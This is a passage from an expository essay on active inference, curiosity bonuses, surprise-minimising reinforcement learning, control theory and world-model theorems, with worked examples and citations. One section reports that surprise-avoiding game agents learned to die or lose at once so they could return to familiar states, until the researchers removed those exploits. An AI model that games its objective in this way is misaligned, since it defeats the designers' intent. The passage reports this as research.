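Giving the agent more to discover would not change its choice in this example. Suppose the object could be any of a thousand equally likely things. Looking would yield 6.91 nats of information. But the preferred probability of 0.4 that chair and table shared would be divided among a thousand inputs, at 0.0004 each, so the surprisal would rise to 7.82 nats and the score would still be 0.92. As long as the agent prefers all the objects equally, looking scores −ln(1 − p), where *p* is the preferred probability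 of darkness. The agent looks if *p* is below one half and stays if it is above, no matter how many objects are possible. So in this example the appeal to curiosity depends on preferences as much as the appeal to fixed priors did.

The bonus also runs out. Once the agent has seen that the object is a chair, looking again would teach it nothing. With equal preferences, light and dark now both score 1.10, and the agent has no reason to choose one over the other. If it slightly prefers darkness, at 0.34 against 0.33 for each object, it will turn on the light, see the chair, and then turn off the light for good. By then it has learned what there is to learn. If the furniture could change, the agent would become uncertain again over time, and the bonus would return.

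Sun and Firestone object that nobody has specified how long the long term is. It could be a day, a lifetime or the history of the species, and a flexible enough time span will fit almost any behaviour. They also point out that people who reread a poem they know by heart, and terminally ill patients who take the trip they always wanted, don't seem to be collecting information for later use. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry and rollercoasters in detail. They regard the free energy principle as a framework for generating hypotheses, and would judge it by whether those hypotheses are good.

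### Does curiosity follow from avoiding surprise?

Seth and colleagues also wrote that the curiosity term arises "naturally out of the mathematical formalism". If curiosity follows from minimising surprisal, any agent that avoids surprise well enough will also explore, but if someone has to add the term, an agent without it may never explore.

Three of the four people who signed that reply also wrote *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which argues that the usual derivation fails. The derivation runs roughly as follows. Agents minimise free energy, so an agent that is consistent must expect its own plans to minimise free energy in the future. Since the future is uncertain, it must minimise the *expected* free energy. Millidge and colleagues reply that the last step relies on a name. They take the formula for ordinary free energy and extend it to future inputs, changing as little as possible.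 They call the result the free energy of the future. Like ordinary free energy, it is never smaller than the surprisal it stands in for. And it has no curiosity bonus. They prove that

expected free energy = free energy of the future − information gain

so the bonus is in the score because somebody subtracted it, or as they put it, it "is present by construction".

In the room with the chair, looking has a free energy of the future of 1.61 instead of 0.92, so an agent with the original preferences stays in the dark by a wider margin. With equal preferences, both plans score 1.10. Millidge and colleagues say that this score discourages exploration, because one way of splitting it up includes information gain as a penalty. In the example, though, the agent is indifferent to information.

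They also offer a replacement that does imply curiosity. Instead of making each input as unsurprising as possible, the agent minimises the divergence between its predicted future as a whole and its preferred one, which produces the same information bonus. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) arrives at information gain by a similar route. Suppose the agent prefers darkness, chairs and tables equally. If it minimises surprisal, an endless succession of chairs scores as well as any other future, because every input has a surprisal of 1.10 nats. If it has to match its preferences, it needs a future in which all three are equally likely. Curiosity follows from this objective, but the objective already favours variety. It also rewards inputs for being unpredictable, in addition to rewarding what the agent would learn from them.

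Later work has mostly moved the addition into the agent's model. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) keep ordinary free energy as the only thing the agent minimises, but add priors to its model, called epistemic priors. These make some futures more probable in advance, including those in which the agent gets clear inputs or learns about the rules of its world. Minimising ordinary free energy under the enlarged model then gives expected free energy, plus a penalty for changing the agent's beliefs. In one of their tests, an agent in a T-shaped maze has to find the arm with the reward, and it can first visit a spot where a cue reveals which arm that is. They conclude that the added priors are necessary and sufficient for such information seeking. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026)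 builds on this approach and summarises it as "keep the objective and change the model".

If the epistemic priors are necessary, minimising surprisal alone doesn't produce this kind of curiosity. An agent with epistemic priors explores because it expects to be learning, much as the woman with the empty hand reaches for a cup because she expects to be holding one. The comparison isn't exact, since epistemic priors depend on the agent's current beliefs and change as it learns, while the expectation of a normal body temperature stays fixed. But the appeal to curiosity is then another appeal to priors, so it also faces the objection that one can explain anything by choosing suitable priors. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), which presents the theory from its proponents' side, also introduces planning "by placing priors over paths to minimise expected free energy". *Reframing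 the Expected Free Energy* (2024) counts four formulations of the score in the literature and treats deriving them all from one definition as a problem in its own right.

Avoiding surprise does lead to a more modest kind of curiosity if the agent plans far enough ahead. Suppose an agent's preferred probabilities are 0.8 for food, 0.18 for darkness and 0.02 for an empty cupboard. One of two cupboards always has food in it, but the agent doesn't know which. An hour in the dark brings 1.71 nats of surprise. Opening a cupboard at random brings 0.22 nats if the food is there and 3.91 if it isn't, for an average of 2.07. An agent that plans one hour ahead therefore stays in the dark. An agent that plans two hours ahead opens a cupboard, because it will then know where the food is and can expect only 0.22 nats in the second hour. Its expected total is 2.29 nats, against 3.43 for staying in the dark.

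This calculation includes no bonus for information. The agent explores because what it learns will help it get food. It has no interest in what is behind a door that never leads to food, though a bonus would give it one. The longer the agent expects to live, the more it will find worth knowing, so Sun and Firestone were right to ask about the time horizon.

### Machines that avoid surprise

All of this concerns an ideal agent. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained actual agents to avoid surprise. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and they rewarded the agents for familiar inputs. After each step, their program fits a simple distribution to everything the agent has seen so far in the current game. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that this distribution gave to the newest input. In Tetris,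 for example, the distribution records how often each square of the board has been full. If a square has been full 10% of the time, the reward for that square is −0.11 nats when it is empty and −2.30 nats when it is full.

Although the agents' only goal was to avoid surprise, many of them became skilful. The Tetris agent learned to clear rows, because a cleared board looks like the boards it has already seen, and after training it played almost perfectly. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. Agents that sought novelty did badly at the same tasks. They kept stacking the Tetris pieces in new patterns until they lost, and they jumped off the cliff because they could fall in a different way each time.

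These worlds are unstable, meaning that surprising things happen even if the agent does nothing in particular. Berseth and colleagues measured this by comparing the entropy (the average surprisal) of the inputs under different agents. In one Doom scenario, a novelty-seeking agent's entropy was 0.3 below that of an agent acting at random, while the surprise-avoiding agent's was 43.1 below. For Tetris, the figures were 1.5 above and 11.9 below. In both games, disorder arose without the agent seeking it, and only skillful play could reduce it. In the Atari game Berzerk, by contrast, the novelty-seeking agent's entropy was 17.2 above the random agent's, but the surprise-avoiding agent's was only 2.9 below, because a random player's inputs were already about as orderly as the surprise-avoiding agent could make them. For this reason, Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly in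 most Atari games.

Even in unstable worlds, the agents found an equivalent of the dark room. In Doom, they learned to die as quickly as possible, because death returned them to the familiar opening scene. In Tetris, they piled the pieces into a single tower and lost at once. Berseth and colleagues mention this in an appendix. They solved it by making the Doom players invulnerable during training and by letting a Tetris episode continue after the board had filled and reset. So the agents became skilful partly because the researchers had removed these easy ways to avoid surprise.

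Berseth and colleagues tested foresight with a task in which enemies chase the agent through a haunted house. A safe room lies at the far end, behind doors that move between episodes. As with the cupboards, searching lowers surprise overall, because the agent meets more surprise at first but much less later. An agent that only avoided surprise didn't explore enough during training to discover the safe room. When the researchers added a curiosity bonus for visiting new places, the agent discovered the room and learned to search for the doors in every episode.

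Fixed priors also have a rough counterpart here. Before a game of Tetris, Berseth and colleagues loaded the agent's record with boards showing a pattern they wanted, such as a checkerboard, as if it had already seen them. The agent then arranged the pieces to resemble a checkerboard.

It is harder to say what these agents learned about their worlds. The distribution that determines their reward is a crude summary of past inputs. For a good Tetris player, it shows little more than that the upper part of the board is usually empty, and it doesn't describe how pieces fall. The part of the program that chooses moves must have learned something about how they fall, or it couldn't clear rows, but the experiments measured scores and surprise and didn't test that part for knowledge.

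### Choosing between quiet and novelty

If avoiding surprise works in unstable worlds and seeking it works in stable ones, an agent could try both and keep whichever suits its surroundings. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that does this. At the start of each episode, it chooses to be rewarded for either familiar or surprising inputs. At the end, it compares the entropy of its inputs with that of a random agent's inputs. The bigger the difference in either direction, the more often it repeats that choice.

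The first experiments used two simple worlds that showed the weaknesses of agents with only one aim. In a static maze, the surprise-avoiding agent stood still, as the dark room argument predicts, while the surprise-seeking agent found the exit. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, the surprise-avoiding agent caught them, which stopped them from moving, while the surprise-seeking agent left them alone. The adaptive agent found the maze's exit, caught more than half of the butterflies in a large field, and learned to survive in Tetris, without being rewarded specifically for any of these achievements.

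The adaptive agent could also choose the wrong aim. In a small field, even a random agent catches most of the butterflies by accident, so catching them hardly distinguishes an agent from a random one. The adaptive agent therefore distinguished itself by avoiding them. In a large field with a middling number of butterflies, it wavered between the two aims. Results on standard video games were mixed. In a simplified version of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, it did about as well as an agent trained on the score. In the full Atari version, it did slightly better than the surprise-seeking agent, while the surprise-avoiding agent scored zero. But in Seaquest and Space Invaders, playing well barely changes the entropy of the inputs, so training an agent on entropy alone gives it little incentive to play well.

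The adaptive agent's rule measures how much influence it has over its inputs. It doesn't measure learning, and surprise-seeking is no guarantee of learning either. An agent that seeks whatever it fails to predict can spend its life in front of a television showing static, which is as useless to it as a dark room. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, propose to reward information gain itself. For an agent that can see the full state of its world, they write the gain as

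information gain = expected surprisal of the next state − the part that no amount of learning would remove

If the agent knows that a coin is fair, the next toss has an expected surprisal of 0.69 nats, and learning can't remove any of it, so the gain is zero. If the agent knows that a coin has two identical sides but not whether they are heads or tails, the expected surprisal is also 0.69 nats, but one toss removes it for all later tosses, so the gain is 0.69 nats. An agent with this reward tosses the second coin once and then has no reason to toss either.

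Furutanpey and Dustdar also subtract a penalty for randomness that learning can't remove. Their agent explores while it has something to learn. When it has finished, only the penalty is left, so it prefers whatever is most predictable. They present this as a way to get both exploration and a preference for predictability from one reward. But once their agent has learned the rest of its environment, it ends up in a dark room, if there is one. Friston's reply doesn't apply to this agent, as they acknowledge, because they gave it no preferences.

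Information gain is hard to calculate, so the version tested in a small maze and a small field of butterflies mostly replaces it with a count of how often the agent has tried each action in each situation. The bonus shrinks as the count rises, whether or not the agent has learned anything, so the agent can lose interest in something it has seen many times but still doesn't understand.

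## When control succeeds, where does the information about the world go?

In one sense, an agent learns less when its inputs carry less information about the world. Successful control has this effect almost by definition. To hold a quantity steady, an agent has to keep outside influences from showing up in it, so if the agent observes only that quantity, it sees little sign of them. Something still has to cancel those influences, and if the agent's actions do so, the information about them moves from the inputs to the actions.

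### Subtracting one's own action

Suppose the weather would push a room's temperature away from 20 °C by a random amount with a variance of 100, so a typical push is 10 degrees. Engineers call such an outside influence a disturbance. An agent can heat or cool the room, and it reads a thermometer whose random errors have a variance of 1. Measured as a distance from 20 °C, its input is

input = disturbance + action + noise

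If everything follows a bell curve, the input carries ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits about the disturbance, where *S* is the variance the disturbance still causes in the input after the agent acts and *N* is the noise variance. If the agent does nothing, *S* is 100 and the input carries 3.33 bits, about enough to tell ten equally likely levels apart.

Now suppose the agent's action cancels nine tenths of the disturbance, which keeps the room much steadier. The remaining tenth has a variance of 1, so the variance of the thermometer reading falls from 101 to 2, and the information it gives about the weather falls to 0.5 bits.

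An agent that kept a record of its heating and cooling can recover the lost information by subtracting its action from the input. The result is the disturbance plus the noise, which is what the thermometer would have shown if the agent had done nothing. It carries 3.33 bits. In this simple example, the action is an exact multiple of the disturbance, so a perfect record of the action would reveal even more. A real controller works from an imperfect estimate. An agent that controls its input by opposing disturbances therefore loses information about the world only if it doesn't track its actions.

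The record has to be accurate, though. If it contains random errors with a variance of 9, the agent can recover only 1.73 bits. People may well have this problem, since the brain weakens the perception of effects that it causes. The agent also has to know what its actions do. It can't use a record that the heater ran for an hour in the subtraction unless it knows how many degrees an hour of heating adds.

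Keeping a record doesn't help an agent that shuts the weather out. Suppose the woman who closed her window also insulates the walls, until only a tenth of the weather's effect gets through. Her input again has a variance of 2 and carries 0.5 bits. But she insulated the walls the same way whatever the weather did afterwards, so she has nothing to subtract, and the rest of the information about the weather never reaches her.

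### How much a controller has to vary

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, formulated a general limit on control that he called the law of requisite variety. A controller can reduce the variety of outcomes only if its own responses are varied enough. In terms of entropy (average surprisal),

entropy of outcomes ≥ entropy of disturbances − entropy of actions

This version holds if, under any one action, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. For example, eight equally likely kinds of weather have an entropy of 3 bits. The choice between a heater's two settings has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so the room's temperature will have an entropy of at least 2 bits. Whatever settings somebody chooses, the room will end up at four or more different temperatures. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online introduction to the subject, applies the same limit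 to modelling, where a system that can represent only two possibilities can't model a third.

Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, connected the law to a theorem from Claude Shannon's information theory about how much error a correction channel can remove from a noisy message. A controller's actions work like such a channel. In the heated room, the fall in variance from 101 to 2 is a fall in entropy of 2.83 bits. A controller can achieve this by adding and removing heat only if its actions carry at least 2.83 bits of information about the disturbance. This limit doesn't apply to the insulated room because most of the weather's variety never reaches it.

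A thermostat gets the information it needs from the temperature of the room, which is also the quantity it keeps steady. Conant and Ashby (1970) therefore point out in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that a regulator driven only by its errors can't be perfect. If the temperature never moved, the thermostat would have nothing to respond to and couldn't oppose the next change in the weather.

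Conant and Ashby call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", and they use a cow to illustrate a better method. When the cow regulates by error, a centre in its brain makes the body generate more heat when the blood cools, so the blood has to cool first. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in the skin detect it, and the cow's temperature rises without falling first. A regulator that senses the cause of a disturbance can in principle cancel the disturbance completely.

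Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, comes close to the opposite view. A controller that relied on sensing causes would fail to oppose any cause it didn't sense, and any mistake in its calculations would add further error. Kennaway simulated a controller that senses only its error and changes its action at a rate proportional to that error, so its action is a running total of past errors. If the disturbance is constant, the error shrinks to zero and the running total stays at the level that cancels the disturbance. If the disturbance varies slowly and at random, some error remains, but in the simulation it was 23 times smaller than the disturbance.

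In another simulation, unmeasurable influences made up a tenth of the disturbance's variance. A device that measured the other nine tenths and cancelled them perfectly would have left errors with a standard deviation of 0.32. Kennaway's controller, which measured none of the disturbance, left a standard deviation of 0.046. So the fact that such a controller can't be perfect matters less than Conant and Ashby suggest, at least when disturbances change slowly. The cow benefits from using both methods, because its blood temperature reflects any disturbance its skin didn't detect.

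### The thermostat and the candle

Many methods for inferring causes from data assume that if one thing affects another, the two will be correlated. Kennaway's main result is that controllers break this assumption systematically. With a fixed target, the simulated controller produced these correlations:

| Pair | Directly connected? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance and input | Yes | 0.043 |
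| Input and action | Yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and action | No, only through the input | −0.999 |

In these simulations, any correlation smaller than about 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero. A household with a very good thermostat would show the same pattern. The weather and the furnace both affect the room's temperature, yet the temperature is correlated with neither. The furnace's output tracks the weather almost perfectly, even though the thermostat has no outdoor sensor. Someone with only the household's records might conclude that heating doesn't warm the room and that the furnace responds directly to the weather.

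Kennaway adds a puzzle in which a lit candle placed near the thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the thermostat registers the candle's heat and turns the furnace down. Someone who knew about the furnace but not the thermostat would see that the furnace burns less when the candle is there, and might look for a candle detector.

Neither collecting more data nor adjusting the controller helps, because the action is uncorrelated with the input. The input determines how fast the action changes, and over a long period a quantity that stays within limits is uncorrelated with its own rate of change, since it rises through each level about as often as it falls through it. But even an agent with no record of its actions can sometimes reconstruct the disturbance from the series of inputs, though it could learn little from any single one. If it remembers every past input and knows its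 own rule, it can add up the errors to work out what it must have done, then subtract that from the input.

The thermostat responds in the same way to a candle, a crowd of guests or a warm afternoon, so a record of its actions shows how much warming it offset but not what caused the warming. In Kennaway's simulation with the unmeasured influences, the action had a correlation of −0.947 with the measured part of the disturbance and −0.311 with the rest, but the action alone wasn't enough to tell the two parts apart. To identify the causes, an agent needs other inputs, such as a view of the candle.

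An outside researcher can detect a controller by experiment. Kennaway describes a test from the psychologist William Powers, in which the researcher applies a disturbance that should change some quantity. If the quantity barely changes, something may be controlling it, and whatever else changed to oppose the disturbance is probably the controller's action. The disturbance must be mild and slow enough for the controller to counteract, or control fails and the disturbance shows up in the input.

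### Does a good regulator have to be a model?

Kennaway's controller works without any representation of the weather, and Kennaway concludes that control doesn't require a model of the environment. Conant and Ashby famously appeared to prove the opposite. In their theorem, a regulator and the rest of a system jointly determine an outcome, and regulation succeeds if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator's actions are a function of the system's states, meaning that it has one fixed response to each state.

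To prove this, suppose that on cold days a regulator sometimes chooses high heat, which brings the room to 20 °C, and sometimes low heat, which brings it to 17 °C. If it shifted its choices towards whichever temperature is already more common overall, the outcomes would become less varied, so it isn't optimal. An optimal regulator's actions on cold days must therefore all lead to the same temperature, and it could drop all but one of them without doing any worse. Once it has done this for every kind of weather, its actions are a function of the weather.

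Conant and Ashby call this function a model, and they infer that a brain must build models of its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently. The theorem supports much less than that. They acknowledge that it allows optimal regulators that aren't models, such as one that switches at random between two equally good heaters, but they dismiss these as unnecessarily complex. Their measure of success is also strange, because a greenhouse controller that held the temperature at a constant 70 °C would count as optimal. Similarly, an agent that only avoids varied inputs would have no reason to leave a dark room.

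The most damaging objection is to calling the function a "model". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, observe that the function could assign the same action to every state. A heater that is always on would then count as a model of the weather. Even a function that varies with the weather only lists responses, and nobody could use it to predict tomorrow's temperature.

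### A clock inside the controller

A related result in control theory, the internal model principle, does require the model to behave like the thing it models. Under certain assumptions, a controller that completely cancels a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them, which it uses to generate the opposing signal.

Suppose the outdoor temperature rises and falls by the same amount every day. Kennaway's controller would always lag slightly behind, because it needs an error before it can change its action. A controller with an internal 24-hour cycle of the right size and timing could cancel the swing completely. Control engineers would say that even Kennaway's controller contains a very small model. Its running total stays constant when there is no error, which makes it a model of a constant disturbance, the kind the controller can cancel completely.

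*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as a simplified copy that changes in step with the original. A twelve-hour clock face is such a model of the 24-hour day. It doesn't distinguish morning from afternoon, but moving the day forward an hour and then reading the clock position gives the same result as moving the hand forward an hour.

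They also asked whether a controller's internal model can be interpreted as updating beliefs by Bayes' rule, as neuroscientists describe the brain doing. They proved that it can, but only as an unusual case. The controller's attributed beliefs change over time to keep up with the disturbance, but on a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on what the controller observes. A controller at this stage has stopped learning from its inputs because its model already supplies everything it needs. The model contains information about the disturbance, although an observer couldn't tell this from the inputs alone.

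The principle requires strong assumptions. The controller must have no influence on the source of the disturbances, and the whole system must reach its target states from any starting point and stay there. Baltieri and colleagues find one of the standard assumptions hard to justify. The principle also doesn't explain how the controller got its model, which could have come from an engineer.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, need fewer assumptions, but they give up the idea that the model is simply inside the controller. They consider any agent that can keep itself and its surroundings within a set of acceptable states indefinitely, given a suitable start. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. (The proof covers systems that change in discrete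 steps and without randomness.)

A made-up thermostat shows how the interpretation works. The room warms by one degree an hour while the heater is on and cools at the same rate while it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. Once the room is in this range, it cycles through 19, 20, 21 and 20 °C. At the start of any hour, the room is at 19 or 20 °C if the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 °C if it is off. An observer can therefore treat "on" and "off" as beliefs that the room is at one of the corresponding temperatures. After each reading, the thermostat's new state matches what someone who knew how the room behaves could conclude, if they were allowed to forget some details.

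The same theorem applies to a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer attributes to it the unchanging belief that everything is in one of the acceptable states. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer must begin by building a model. Insulation is much more like the doorstop than the detective, which fits with how little the woman learned about the weather from her insulated walls.

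An observer can't tell which mechanism a regulator uses just by watching it. Ashby's textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes a heavy wheel on a spring and an electrical circuit that respond identically to every sequence of inputs, so no test of their inputs and outputs could distinguish them. Anyone who claims that an agent "contains" a model therefore needs to specify whether the model is part of the mechanism or something an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour.

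### A light-seeker with the wrong physics

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal copy of it. *An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2017) supports this view with a simulated agent, although active inference is usually associated with detailed world models. The agent is a small vehicle with two wheels, two light sensors, and a speed sensor for each wheel. Its model consists of the expectation that each wheel's speed will match the brightness at the light sensor on the opposite side. The model doesn't include the location of the light or of the vehicle.

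The vehicle's model assumes that light turns its wheels, which is physically false, but its motors act to fulfil its predictions about wheel speed. If the light is on the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel turns faster, and the vehicle turns towards the light. Ten vehicles with random starting positions and headings all did this. One vehicle's free energy reached its minimum after about 0.05 seconds, although the vehicle took about 2 seconds to reach the light. It had no target brightness, so its predictions came true long before it arrived.

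The result also depended on how much confidence the vehicle had in each part of its model. When Baltieri and Buckley gave it high confidence in its wheel sensors and low confidence in the link between light and speed, it still estimated the brightness correctly but didn't move. Its estimates were as good as when it did move, so moving successfully didn't require any extra knowledge.

However, the vehicle can do only one thing. To make it flee from the light, Baltieri and Buckley had to change its expectations so that each wheel matched the sensor on its own side. They made further changes to get a vehicle that slowed down near the light and another that avoided the light but sped up away from it. The knowledge of how to produce each behavior belonged to the researchers, and the vehicle couldn't switch between behaviors on request.

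### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent which can pursue many different goals on request must have learned a model of its world, meaning the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state. The goals can require a long sequence of steps or offer a choice between sequences. The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the agent can always see the current state and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change.

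They extract the model by offering the agent something like a series of bets. Suppose that pressing a stove's igniter lights the gas 70% of the time. The agent can choose between two tasks: to press the igniter 100 times and get at most 50 flames, or to press it 100 times and get more than 50. Its first action commits it to one task. A competent agent chooses the second task, because it is far more likely to succeed. If the threshold were 90 flames, a competent agent would choose the first. By raising the threshold step by step and noting where the agent switches, an observer can estimate the probability without looking inside the agent. The error of the estimate is at most

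√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

*P* is the true probability, and *n* is the greatest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle. δ measures the agent's incompetence, so an agent with δ = 0.1 is always at least 90% as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. For that agent and the igniter, goals of 101 steps determine the probability to within 0.07, and goals of 10,001 steps determine it to within 0.007. The error can still be large compared with a small probability, so an agent can be good at long tasks and know little about rare events.

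The guarantee covers only agents that are competent at every goal of the required length. Real agents aren't, so Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply. The models they extracted from the agents were still accurate on average, and the error shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate expected from the theorem.

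The result provably fails for agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not whether it works 51% or 99% of the time. Nobody can work out any of the probabilities from its behaviour, even if the agent is optimal.

So the light-seeking vehicle isn't a counterexample. It has one fixed goal, its expectations concern only the present moment, and nobody can offer it a bet. If it could approach the light, flee from it and visit several lights in a requested order, all nearly as well as possible, it would have to contain a model of what its wheels do. The two results also use the term "world model" differently. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to anything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, can be viewed as containing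 a world model implicitly. The theorem uses that last sense. Richens and colleagues add that they haven't shown that the agent uses the model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent can always see the state of the world, which most agents can't do. It also allows agents that choose at random, provided they are more than half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. The theorem then applies even to an agent whose input is always the same. Such an agent has no deadline, so it can wander at random until it has happened to press the igniter 100 times, and it needs knowledge only for its first action, when it chooses between the bets. Cifuentes warns that the result might be false if the agent also had to be quick.

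The theorem depends, though, on the goals being about states of the world. An agent with a constant input could achieve such a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes points out that if the goals were about inputs instead, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the world. An agent that always sees a blank screen, and whose goal is to see a blank screen, succeeds whatever it does. Active inference usually defines preferences over inputs, as the expected free energy score does, so the theorem guarantees nothing about such an agent unless its inputs reveal the state of the world. Cifuentes leaves open how much of the world one could reconstruct from an agent that is optimal only at controlling what it sees.

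## Can a learner act well on a false model and never find out?

An agent that opposes disturbances can subtract the effects of its own actions from its inputs to recover what its control has hidden, but only if it has learned what those effects are. If it learns them while it is in control, its data may fit several models equally well, and then it can't find out which one is right by collecting more data or by wanting more strongly to learn.

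### Two models that fit the same data

Take a room whose temperature changes every hour by this rule:

next state = 0.9 × state + 0.5 × action + noise

The state is the distance from the target temperature, and the action is heating (positive) or cooling (negative). The noise is random, with a variance of 1. Left alone, the room keeps 90% of any deviation for the next hour, and a unit of heating adds half a degree. To keep the room as steady as possible, the agent always sets

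action = −1.8 × state

Half of 1.8 is 0.9, so the action cancels the carried-over deviation and leaves only noise.

Now suppose the agent believes a different model:

next state = 1.8 × state + 1.0 × action + noise

In this model, deviations nearly double every hour and the heater is twice as powerful as it really is. But under the agent's rule these two terms also cancel, so the false model predicts exactly the same inputs and recommends exactly the same action as the true one. The agent controls the room as well as anyone could, and nothing it observes will ever count against its model.

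The models' predictions diverge only if the agent acts differently. If a new rule on energy use limited the action to −0.9 × state, 0.45 of each deviation would carry over to the next hour, but the false model predicts 0.9. The agent would therefore expect the temperature's variance to rise to 5.26, when it would rise only to 1.25. If the heater broke, the agent would expect the temperature to move ever further from the target, though it would typically stay within two or three degrees.

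An agent can even reach this model by learning. Suppose it assumes that a unit of heating adds a full degree, and estimates only the carry-over. It starts with the correct value, 0.9, so it sets its action to −0.9 × state. It then sees 0.45 of each deviation carry over. Since it thinks its action removed another 0.9, it raises its estimate to 1.35 and acts more strongly. New data lead it to raise the estimate to 1.575, and it eventually settles at 1.8, where its error about the carry-over cancels its error about the heater.

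*Self tuning regulators* (1975) reports a similar result for controllers that re-estimate a simple model as they run. They reach the best possible control even if the real system has a noise term that the model leaves out.

### One equation, two unknowns

Engineers call a system identifiable if enough data would single out the right model. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, use a system like the room to show how identifiability can fail. If the true coefficients are *a* for the state and *b* for the action, and the agent always sets action = −*g* × state, the data fit these coefficients equally well:

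a + kg and b + k

Here *k* can be any number. In the room example, *g* is 1.8, and *k* = 0.5 gives the false model. With *k* = −1, the coefficients are −0.9 and −0.5. An agent using this model would believe that heating cools the room, but it would still choose the correct action, −1.8 × state.

Because the action is always the same multiple of the state, the agent sees only their combined effect, *a* − *bg*. This gives it one equation with two unknowns, *a* and *b*. Knowing *g* doesn't help, as Gustavsson and colleagues note, but already knowing *a* or *b* does.

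A second rule also helps. If the agent spends some hours using −0.9 × state, it sees a carry-over of 0.45. It now has two equations, *a* − 1.8*b* = 0 and *a* − 0.9*b* = 0.45, and only the true values of *a* and *b* satisfy both. Gustavsson and colleagues prove that for a system with one action and one measured quantity, switching between two suitably different rules is enough. Adding an independent signal to the action works too.

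An agent that never varied its rule generally can't confirm afterwards that its model was right. Whether its data were sufficient depends on how complicated the real system is, and data from a single fixed rule may not reveal that. The problem also arises in industry. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) warns that engineers may be able to determine a system's properties when they vary its inputs freely, but not when a controller sets them.

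### When the false model is expensive

The false model of the room did no harm while the rule stayed the same, because almost every model that fitted the data led to the same action. This is peculiar to agents whose only goal is to keep something steady. According to *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026), the problem is harder when actions also carry a penalty, because acting nearly optimally then doesn't provide enough information to find the optimal rule.

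Suppose the agent in the room incurs an hourly penalty equal to the square of the state plus the square of the action. The best rule is then about −0.62 × state, with an average penalty of 2.12 an hour. Now suppose the agent believes that the coefficients are 1.45 and 1.05 instead of 0.9 and 0.5. The best rule under that model is −1.0 × state, so the agent adopts it and expects 1.45 − 1.05 = 0.40 of each deviation to carry over. The true fraction is 0.9 − 0.5, which is also 0.40, so the agent observes what it expected.

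The agent even predicts its own costs correctly, at 2.38 an hour. Every figure it checks matches its expectations, yet its costs stay 12% higher than necessary indefinitely.

### Learners that stop learning

An agent that keeps updating its model can still get stuck. The obvious way to learn on the job is to act as if the current best estimate were true, observe the result, update the estimate, and repeat. Engineers call this certainty equivalence. *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates* (Taylor and Anderson, 1976) simulated this method in a system with two unknown parameters and found that the estimates converged to the true values. *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control* (Lai and Robbins, 1982) then gave a counterexample in which the learner's actions could get stuck at the edge of the permitted range.

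The edge turned out not to be essential. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, study a learner that sees

response = θ × action + noise

and has to estimate θ. One of their applications is a doctor who knows what the standard dose does and wants to know how patients respond to a different one. The action is then the change from the standard dose.

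In the simulation, θ is 2.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and the learner sets its action to its estimate minus 1, so the right action is 1.5. Out of 2,000 runs, about 20% settled on an estimate of 1 instead of 2.5 and were still there after 30,000 steps.

When the estimate is 1, the doctor chooses an action of 0, and a patient on the standard dose reveals nothing about θ. Learning can also stall when the estimate is merely close to 1, because the information in an observation is proportional to the square of the action. At an estimate of 1.1 the action is only 0.1, so the doctor needs 100 patients to learn as much as from the first one, whose dose changed by 1. The estimate hardly moves, so the next action is about as small. Keskin and Zeevi prove that the estimate converges to the truth if the sum of the squared actions grows without limit. Otherwise it converges to the uninformative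 value, which happens with a probability above zero.

Prior knowledge can remove the trap. If the doctor could rule out every value of θ below 2, she would always change the dose by at least 1 and would certainly find the truth.

The doctor uses every observation she gets, but she never chooses an action for what it would teach her. Unlike the woman with the closed window, who had no incentive to learn, the doctor would benefit from a better estimate.

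### Right about what happens, wrong about what would have happened

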